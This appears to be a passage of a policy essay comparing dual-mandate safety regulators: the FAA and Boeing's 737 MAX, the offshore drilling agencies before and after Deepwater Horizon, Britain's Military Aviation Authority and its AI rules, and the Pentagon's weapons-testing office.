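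The practical case for delegation is strong. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone else. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and it approved the aircraft in March 2017.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make its nose rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

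Much of what outsiders know about the certification comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

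In 2017 Boeing found that a warning meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAXs. It planned to fix the fault in 2020, and an authorised representative agreed to the delay. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. This gave staff a reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials responsible for training did not know that Boeing had changed the software so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far each time it switched on.

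In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA had also given way to Boeing at times. After Boeing objected to better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, FAA managers overruled their own engineers, who wanted it.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they had some political reason to judge an agency in a Republican administration harshly. But much of their evidence came from Boeing's own records. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

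Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority in 1996, but it still pressed the agency to help manufacturers. In October 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash, it directed the FAA by law to make fuller use of delegation.

### The reforms of 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed how it worked. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, with penalties for hiding it. The FAA must approve each new member of a company's certification unit and assign that person an FAA adviser. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the findings that depend on them. Congress also made it illegal for company managers to interfere with the unit's work.

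Another provision bars the FAA from rewarding its employees for meeting certification schedules. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended weakening incentives in this way, and the change probably matters more to an FAA engineer than the wording of the agency's mandate.

Congress soon relaxed one of its new rules. The 2020 law required modern cockpit alert systems on any aircraft that the FAA certified after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and a redesign would have caused long delays, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The waiver was not simply a favour to Boeing, because pilots also had a reasonable argument for keeping the same cockpit across all versions of the aircraft. But it showed that Congress could weaken a safety limit when that limit delayed a product.

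In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then capped Boeing's production of the aircraft, which cost the company a lot of money. The next month an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing had made its certification unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through their pay. The FAA now had more information and was more willing to stop the company, but Boeing still employed many of the people checking its designs.

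### The agency that leased, collected and inspected

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to coordinate offshore work that had been split between two agencies. The Bureau of Land Management had sold the leases, while the Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected royalties, the share of production that companies owe the government. A commission had found that the Geological Survey's scientists were failing to collect several hundred million dollars a year. MMS took over all the offshore work, leasing seabed to oil companies, inspecting their rigs and collecting what they owed. It also collected royalties from federal land onshore.

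On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and several million barrels of oil escaped. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well was not sealed. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had no rule that required the test or explained how to interpret it.

Investigators had already found that some of the agency's royalty staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had had sexual relationships with people in the industry. They had also found that employees in a Louisiana inspection office had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. In May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and ordered the agency split up. The royalty staff moved to a separate office that October. In October 2011, the rest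 became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

The new safety bureau had its own director and budget, but its methods were slow to change. Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that it still investigated accidents under policies from before the disaster.

### Carrigan's defence of the drilling agency

In the research behind *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan disputes the idea that collecting money made MMS a lax regulator. The royalty and offshore divisions hardly worked together. In September 2008, about 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado, while less than 1% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Louisiana and 56% in Colorado. The two divisions' computer systems were not fully linked, and offshore staff did not always pass on corrected production figures that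 the royalty staff needed, which suggests that inspectors were not trying to increase royalties.

Critics also pointed out that MMS could pay for some of its offshore work with money from oil companies. That money was rent on leases that were not yet producing oil. Approving a well could eventually end the rent, so the rent gave MMS no obvious reason to approve wells faster. Congress also decided in advance how much MMS could keep. After Congress let MMS spend the rent more widely in 1997, the budget for regulation grew by 28% over twelve years.

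Leasing and safety were much more closely connected, because the same division handled both, often using the same studies. Carrigan accepts that this allowed development to come before safety, but he attributes the emphasis on development mainly to presidents, Congress and a public that wanted more oil. Congress had pushed the Forest Service towards timber in much the same way.

His argument about royalties is convincing. His argument about leasing gives good reason to doubt that separating the jobs would be enough, since the head of a separate safety bureau would still answer to an Interior Secretary who wanted more drilling. But it is a weaker reason to keep the jobs together. A safety director with no leasing targets can at least object openly when the Secretary wants to go faster, while a director with both jobs may settle the conflict before anyone outside hears of it.

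### What a comparison of 144 agencies can show

Carrigan also tested whether MMS was typical. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office scored nearly every federal programme from 0 to 100 on how well it met its goals. He combined the scores for 144 agencies. The 38 that mixed regulation with other work averaged 47.9, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The standard error of the difference was 3.75 points, so a 95% confidence interval is roughly

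9.0 ± 2 × 3.75, or 1.5 to 16.5 points.

The mixed agencies probably did worse, but the true gap could be trivial or very large. The estimated gap stayed at about 9.5 points after adjustment for each agency's funding and political leanings. Together with the mixing of tasks, these factors explained only about 11% of the variation in scores, so most of the differences in agency performance have other causes.

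The mixed agencies did about equally badly at both kinds of work, scoring 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. If they had been neglecting regulation to concentrate on promotion, their regulation score should have been lower. Staff surveys showed confusion about priorities, but this accounted for only part of the gap. In his 2018 article, Carrigan found that agencies with several programmes struggled largely because they had to take conflicting positions towards the same people. An agency does this when it sells a company a lease and then stops it from drilling.

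The scores have serious limits as evidence about safety. They measured progress towards goals that each agency had helped to set, so a lax regulator could score well by meeting easy ones. Officials in George W. Bush's White House also gave higher marks to agencies with more conservative reputations. A difference in reputation as large as the one between the Labor and Interior Departments raised the score by about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing tasks. The average of 63.3 for agencies that only regulated is unreliable because there were just 11 of them.

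Carrigan could not compare the same agency before and after a split either. Governments may combine jobs because the jobs depend on each other, and such jobs could be just as hard for two agencies to do. The study gives some reason to expect trouble from a dual mandate, but we cannot use it to predict whether dividing a particular agency would improve safety.

### The offshore agencies merge again

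On 3 April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would recombine the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. It said this would improve coordination while "maintaining all existing regulatory protections" (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul*, 2026). Watt had created MMS for much the same reason in 1982. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The merger did not include the royalty office.

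Carrigan's work gives the department a fair argument, because leasing and safety staff do need each other's knowledge of the seabed. But according to Northey and Stevenson's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (2026), the new agency was to manage a larger leasing programme after both bureaus had already lost scores of staff. The administration wanted to cut a further 20%. E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) reports that senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate whether the merger removed the "firewall" between development and safety.

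The merged agency soon had to set a safety limit. On 3 August, the department proposed changes through the agency to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, presenting them as a way to advance "American Energy Dominance" (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). The changes may be sensible, and it is too early to judge the merger by its accident record.

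The merger does show how weakly the 2010 reform protected the safety bureau. Salazar had divided MMS by order, so Burgum could reverse most of the division with another order. The president could not merge the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the Department of Energy by order, because Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion by law.

### Changing who holds the information

A new mandate changes what officials are supposed to prioritize, but they can still act only on what they know. After 1996 the FAA's first duty was safety, but Boeing still decided which test results the agency saw. The offshore safety bureau also depended on oil companies for much of what it knew about a well. The 2020 disclosure rules addressed this reliance on companies for information more directly than the 1996 change to the FAA's mandate had.

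| Question | The FAA and Boeing during MAX certification | The FAA and Boeing since the 2020 law | MMS | The offshore safety bureau, 2011 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The president appoints the FAA's head for five years, with the Senate's consent; Boeing chose its representatives | The same, but the FAA must approve new representatives | The Interior Secretary | The Interior Secretary |
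| Who sets the budget? | Congress funded the FAA; Boeing paid its representatives | The same | Congress, partly from rent on leases | Congress, separately from leasing |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | Mostly Boeing | Mostly Boeing, with a stronger duty to share it | The companies and the agency's engineers | The companies and the bureau's engineers |
| Can the body stop work, or only advise? | The FAA could refuse approval or ground aircraft | The same | It could refuse permits and stop drilling | The same |
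| Who sees its findings? | The FAA saw what Boeing passed on | The FAA sees more; Congress gets expert reviews | Mainly the Interior Department | The department, and the public through accident reports |
| Who can waive its rules? | The FAA | The FAA; Congress exempted two MAX versions | The agency | The bureau |

Safety information helps only if officials share it and act on it quickly enough. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS, its automated flight-control software. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Its managers expected the reminder to reduce the risk enough in the meantime. The second crash came three months after the analysis, and the public did not see the estimate until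 a congressional hearing in December 2019.

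## Britain's military air safety regulator and its rules for military AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence operates military aircraft and also houses the body that regulates their safety. It created this regulator in 2010, after a fire destroyed a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft and an inquiry blamed both the ministry and its contractors. For AI, the ministry instead leaves most safety decisions to the organisations that develop or use each system.

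### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. It had just refuelled in mid-air, and some of the fuel probably overflowed into a bay beside the wing, where it touched a very hot air pipe. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire extinguishers.

In May 2008 the coroner, Andrew Walker, said that the Nimrod had never been airworthy and that the ministry should ground the fleet, but ministers refused. They had already asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009 with 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

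The ministry had recently paid for a safety case that should have identified the danger. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems wrote most of the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, the ministry's Nimrod project team completed it, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that they all assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the project team. QinetiQ approved work it had not properly checked. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He wanted to rename such documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that a system was safe.

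He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation. The ministry's logistics chief had set a goal of reducing support costs by 20% in five years, and a former senior officer told the review that people who wanted promotion had learned to watch their budgets more closely than airworthiness. So many people and committees shared responsibility for airworthiness that nobody was clearly in charge. The head of the Nimrod project team held authority for airworthiness but also had to meet cost targets, a conflict that the Columbia board had criticised at NASA.

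Cost pressure helps to explain why the ministry later failed to notice the fault, but not the fault itself, because engineers had fitted the pipe and the refuelling equipment between 1969 and 1989, before these cuts. The Nimrod case also shows that an independent adviser adds little if it does not do the checking.

### A regulator inside the ministry

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons that he would create a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010. Atherton (2014), in *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)*, counted 250 staff, 60% of them from the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's *MAA Charter* required the MAA to be "independent and autonomous" while remaining part of the ministry. The Defence Secretary appointed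 its head, who reported to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

In April 2015 the ministry put the MAA and its other safety regulators into a new Defence Safety Authority. An air marshal led the new body, and a more junior officer, an air vice-marshal, took over the MAA, according to Civil Service World's *MoD launch integrated Defence Safety Authority*.

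The MAA writes the air safety rules, approves aircraft designs and the companies that maintain them, and decides whether to grant waivers. It can withhold or withdraw an approval, which may ground an aircraft. But the person who usually decides to stop flying is a "duty holder", a commander personally responsible for the risk to people in and around the aircraft. In 2014, for example, the RAF could not be sure its air cadet gliders were airworthy, so it stopped flying them without waiting for a crash and accepted a long interruption to cadet training.

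The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) gives regulators the power to enforce their rules and requires an appeals process for anyone who objects, but it does not mention grounding aircraft. It also promises that the authority will have sufficient resources and will not face undue financial, political or operational pressure.

The authority's director general also decides whether to open a formal inquiry into a death, a serious injury or the loss of an aircraft, and approves the members of the inquiry panel. The Military Aviation Authority's *Service Inquiries and Non-Statutory Inquiries* allows commanders to hold their own, less formal inquiries. The ministry publishes many of the reports from formal inquiries after removing sensitive details. The director general writes an annual safety report for the ministry's leaders and the Defence Secretary, several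 of which the ministry has published.

No British military aircraft accident since 2010 has killed as many people as the loss of the Nimrod. However, such accidents are rare and the air force has shrunk, so this record is weak evidence of the regulator's effect.

### Limits on the regulator's independence

The director general's mandate looks like a legal one but has no protection in law. The Defence Secretary signs the charter and can amend it, much as one US Interior Secretary could undo another's division of the offshore drilling agency. The reporting line has already changed twice. The *Formation of Defence Safety Authority (DSA)* notice made the first director general "directly accountable" to the Defence Secretary in 2015. In 2018 the authority's head still answered only to the Defence Secretary, according to NRI Digital's *Inside the UK DSA*. The 2023 charter put the Second Permanent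 Secretary back between the two.

This matters less than it may seem, because the Second Permanent Secretary does not command the forces that fly the aircraft. The director general also kept the right, granted by the Ministry of Defence's *DSA Charter* (2015), to take an unresolved concern straight to the Defence Secretary. But an official who wants to avoid embarrassing the ministry now sees the regulator's work before the Defence Secretary does.

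The director general must be a serving officer, and the charter sets no fixed term, whereas the director of the US Navy's reactor programme has an eight-year term. Alan Gillespie, who took the post in November 2024, had earlier commanded several RAF units and run the MAA, according to his official biography, *Air Marshal Alan Gillespie*. Such a career gives a regulator knowledge that few outsiders have. But the regulator may have to criticise former colleagues, and a head who hopes for another military post depends on the people he regulates.

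The authority also investigates accidents that its own rules may have failed to prevent. British civil aviation avoids this conflict by having one body write the rules and another investigate crashes. Military inquiry panels can still criticise the regulator, and publishing their reports helps, but the director general chooses the panel members.

### Who writes the rules for AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set five principles for military AI. Teams must consider how a system affects people, make someone responsible for it, understand it well enough to use it, reduce bias and harm, and show that it is reliable. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) explains that a civilian government body helped to write the principles.

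The ministry also took advice from an ethics panel of officials, academics and people from industry. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020) called for "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge". The panel first met in March 2021 and was supposed to meet every quarter, according to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023). The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) record its tenth meeting, when a quarterly schedule would have produced about sixteen. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military drones, blamed the infrequent meetings on the ministry's slow progress on ethics rather than on the panel, whose members seemed keen.

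The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel had no power to make decisions. The Second Permanent Secretary chaired it, and the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Members* (2024) lists an engineer from BAE Systems, a major supplier. Including an industry engineer was reasonable on a panel that only advised, because an engineer can explain what is feasible. The panel influenced the 2022 principles. But when it discussed the ministry's detailed AI rules in May 2024, officials no longer wanted comments on the text, only on how to put it into practice, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

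Those rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive the ministry published that November. The ministry's Director General Delivery and Strategy owns the directive, and two other bodies manage it. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on AI ethics, and the Defence AI Centre helps teams develop and adopt AI. The directive therefore comes partly from a body that promotes military AI. In its cover note, the ministry accepts that some ideas for AI systems may be impossible to deliver safely, but thinks it "much more likely" that any given idea could work if teams follow the rules. The Nimrod's engineers made a similar assumption, although they had thirty years of flights to support it.

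Many of the technical requirements are nonetheless strict. Teams must define the conditions in which a system will work, and test it within those conditions, at their edges and beyond them. They must keep separate data for training, testing and final checks. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour, because a model that learns something new can get worse at things it used to do well.

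### Who approves a system and who can bend the rules

Each project receives one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A senior committee for the whole ministry, such as the one that approves large investments |
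| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army |

The rating depends on residual risk, the danger that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose a team builds software that picks out military vehicles in drone video, and rates the danger of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one as severe. The team then has a human operator check the software's output and decides this lowers the danger to moderate. The project no longer needs approval from outside the team's organisation, even if tired operators will miss many of the software's mistakes. An independent reviewer should therefore check the effect of the safeguards before the team settles the rating. The directive recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but does not require it.

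Projects that use AI in weapons, or in novel or contentious ways, get special attention and may have to be referred to the policy unit. The wording does not make clear whether all such projects must be referred or only the riskier ones. The public can read the directive but not the guidance on how to score a risk.

The directive also lets teams "tailor" requirements they cannot meet. They must assess and manage the extra risk, but do not need permission from a separate regulator. The cover note calls the directive an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. Allowing this delay was sensible in 2024, when some of the necessary tests did not exist, but the ministry set no deadline. If a system causes severe harm or behaves unacceptably, the organisation must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. No outside body is responsible for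 enforcing this.

Each Ministry of Defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Royal Navy to the Defence Safety Authority itself. These officers champion responsible use, set up procedures and training, and send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement on whether their organisation follows the AI rules. They do not test or certify systems. They work for the organisations whose AI they oversee and also oversee its adoption, so they too have a dual mandate.

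The ministry described the arrangement as being at a "formative stage" in October 2025. Every officer's statement mentioned the need for more qualified staff, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. The ministry also reported that governance matched the level of AI activity in each organisation. Both findings could be true while organisations use little AI, but the shortage becomes more dangerous as they use more. The ministry deserves credit for admitting the shortage in a published summary. But the summary names no system that an officer delayed or rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules have ever stopped one.

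### Faster adoption in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended a Digital Targeting Web, a network that uses AI to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The government accepted the recommendation and promised £1 billion for the network, with a first version due in 2026 and a fuller one in 2027. The ministry's cyber command and its procurement group lead the project, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Under the ministry's policy, the network will support human decisions and people will remain responsible for them.

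But human checks take time. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* quotes one European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. If each check took an officer ten minutes, checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A military that wants that many targets has to employ those people, check less carefully or leave more to the software.

In the summer of 2026, some ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but that the forces needed to be able to remove that person "when required". The 2022 requirement for human involvement is ministry policy, so ministers could weaken it without asking Parliament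 to change the law.

Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) describes two other changes. The ministry gave £100 million to Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development) and exempted it from some of the usual financial and procedural controls. It also replaced the ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK sees this as a retreat from ethics, but the change of name doesn't necessarily mean weaker advice. The new group's membership and published minutes will be better evidence. The exemptions are hard to judge without a list of the controls the taskforce may skip.

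That summer, Britain had three defence secretaries within a few months, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). Burnham's government continued to promote military AI, agreeing in August to train British systems on Ukrainian battlefield data and announcing an AI partnership with the United States in September. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. They also warn that Britain relies heavily on American technology. This makes independent checks harder, since a foreign supplier may not want to share its data or explain how its model works.

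The ministry also disclosed in November that it does not centrally track when staff use AI to write policy documents, and that it leaves them to verify the results (Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This is less serious than using AI in weapons, and tracking every chatbot query would waste time, but an invented fact in a policy document could still affect a decision about weapons.

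### Aircraft and AI compared

| Question | Military aircraft | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The Defence Secretary confirms the director general, who has no fixed term | Each organisation appoints its own responsible AI officer |
| Who sets the budget? | The ministry, which has promised sufficient resources | Mostly the organisation that develops or uses the AI |
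| Who holds the technical knowledge? | Manufacturers and air force engineers, with a specialist regulator to check them | Suppliers and project teams, with too few experts to check them |
| Can the body stop a system, or only advise? | The regulator can enforce rules and withhold approvals; commanders usually stop flights | Senior officials can refuse risky projects; the ethics panel could only advise |
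| Who sees its findings? | The ministry's leaders, and the public through many inquiry reports | The Second Permanent Secretary; the public sees a general summary |
| Who can waive its rules? | The regulator | The organisation running the project, after assessing the risk |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is who approves exemptions. An air force commander who needs an exemption from an air safety rule must ask someone who is not responsible for the mission, while an AI team can often agree exemptions from its rules within its own organisation.

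The Second Permanent Secretary has a large role in both arrangements. Under the AI rules, this official received the organisations' annual statements, chaired the ethics panel and could approve the riskiest projects. This keeps the panel's advice close to the decision-maker, who has no particular project to deliver. But the official may also receive warnings about a system they approved.

AI on board an aircraft falls under both sets of rules, so the safety evidence for software that helps to fly a drone has to satisfy both the air safety regulator and the AI directive. The regulator has a much smaller role when software on the ground recommends what the drone should attack.

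### Regulating software that changes every few weeks

Aviation regulators already handle frequent changes by approving a design, letting trusted companies make minor changes, and reviewing major ones themselves. This is harder with AI because a small change to a model can have a large effect on its behaviour. Even in aviation, Boeing made its MCAS software much more powerful without the knowledge of the officials responsible for pilot training. A regulator for AI would have to judge an update by how the system performs afterwards, not by how much code changed.

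Testing can take longer than the gap between updates. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a recognition system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. If the system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the regulator needs

(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000.

A computer could run 3,000 recorded scenes in hours, but 3,000 field trials at 20 a day would take 150 days. A supplier that releases a new version every four weeks would release five more in that time. Earlier results still help if the versions behave alike, but the regulator has to show that they do.

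A workable version of the air safety model would probably combine both kinds of test. The regulator could keep a private set of recorded scenes, test every update on them, and reserve field trials for new uses or for updates whose results had changed. An urgent security fix might have to enter service before testing is complete, under an approval that expires unless the team finishes the remaining tests.

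The ministry would not need a new law to try this. The 2023 charter already lets the Defence Safety Authority's director general appoint regulators for "appropriate and defined areas", so AI could become one of them. Finding staff would be harder, because the new regulator would compete for experts that the rest of the ministry already lacks.

The charter's scope would also need to change. It covers health, safety and environmental protection in defence, and the authority's inquiries deal mainly with accidents. The authority has a clear reason to investigate if a drone crashes into a house because its software failed. But if the software mistakes that house for a military target and a commander approves the strike, the case may fall outside the authority's remit because the drone has worked normally. Families in another country may also struggle to find out that AI played any part in the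 decision. An AI regulator would need the power to demand records of what the software recommended and to investigate harm to people outside the armed forces.

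## The Pentagon's independent weapons testing office

The Pentagon already has an office that judges whether new weapons work and does not answer to the officials who buy them. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because the Army, Navy and Air Force were testing weapons they wanted to buy. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Army's new anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, was failing tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

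Operational testing means trying a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, to see whether it is effective and suitable for ordinary military users. A weapon is effective if a unit can carry out its mission with it, and suitable if it is reliable, safe and practical to maintain. Developmental testing comes earlier and checks whether the weapon meets its specifications. For example, engineers can measure a rifle's rate of fire on a clean range during developmental testing, but in an operational test, tired soldiers use the rifle in the mud.

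The services still run the operational tests, but for larger programmes the director approves the test plans and writes a separate assessment of the results. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

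### What the law protects

Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director at any time but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director has no fixed term, and therefore less job security than the head of the Navy's reactor programme.

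The director can take a concern to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The law also makes the office independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. Until 1993 this protection was stronger, because the director reported directly to the Secretary.

Each year the director must send a report to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the Secretary to soften the findings. The services can add comments in an appendix. If the report is classified, Congress must also get an unclassified version. The director must list any waivers of testing requirements and assess the concerns they raise.

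The director, not the services, decides which records and data are necessary and can see all of them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board relies on similar wording in its dispute with the Department of Energy. The director may also send observers to any operational test.

The armed forces usually buy a new weapon in small numbers first. The strongest protection is that they cannot move a major programme to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon is effective and suitable. Contractors' employees who worked on a weapon may not run its operational tests. Under the U.S. Code, a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

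However, the director cannot block a weapon. The Secretary has to wait for the director's report but can buy the weapon even if the report is damning. If the department wants to use a weapon before deciding on full production, the report can come afterwards. The Navy, for instance, plans to declare its AARGM-ER missile operational early in fiscal 2027, before its operational tests. The missile succeeded in only one of three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025, according to FlightGlobal.

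The director can refuse to approve a test plan but rarely does. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office reported refusing one test plan and one broader testing strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations, while approving 87 other plans. The director has no authority over developmental testing, when faults are cheaper to fix. The law requires the office to judge whether a weapon works for its users, but not whether it endangers civilians.

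### Two weapons that tested badly

The Sergeant York was a tank chassis fitted with two 40-millimetre guns and a radar, built to protect armoured units from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army began buying it in 1982, before finishing realistic tests. In 1985 soldiers tried it in mock battles and against target drones. The testing office's first director, Jack Krings, reported that it did not protect friendly forces adequately and was out of order too often. That August, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it. He said the gun was not enough of an improvement on existing weapons to justify the remaining cost.

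The gun already had many critics in Congress and the press, so the office does not deserve all the credit. But Weinberger could now cite the results of realistic tests instead of choosing between the Army's assurances and the critics' complaints.

In October 2001 the office reported that the Air Force's Predator drone was neither effective nor suitable, partly because it coped badly with poor weather. The Air Force was already flying Predators over Afghanistan and kept buying them for years. The testers were probably right about the drone's faults, but commanders badly wanted an aircraft that could watch one place for most of a day, even if only in good weather. If the office had been able to veto the Predator, it might have kept a useful aircraft out of the war. But an office that can only advise has influence only if the Secretary is willing to listen.

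### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he also put its senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its support contracts and named a Navy testing official, Carroll Quade, as acting director. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field the best weapons quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

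Counts of the office's staff before the cuts differ. The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) lists civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Warren and Norcross, also citing GAO, put the number before the cuts at 126. On any of these counts, the office lost more than 60% of its civilian posts, although it later regained some.

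The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, partly by merging entries. Dividing programmes by the civilian posts in GAO's table gives a rough measure of the workload:

| | Programmes | Civilian posts | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 265 | 89 | 3.0 |
| Just after the order | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

The workload probably rose more than these figures show, because they leave out contractors. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, had supplied analysis and managed the test data. After Hegseth ended its contract, the office's staff had trouble getting that data for about two months. They told GAO that they now had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and that the armed forces were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also stopped overseeing operational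 tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025).

Hegseth had some grounds for reform. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. In December 2025 it also criticised the testing policies that cover most of the Pentagon's weapons spending, because they largely failed to involve testers early or have them test repeatedly during development. Testers who join only at the end of development are more likely to cause delay. But the office needs enough staff to get involved early, and Warren and Norcross wrote that the department had not justified the cuts to Congress by May 2026.

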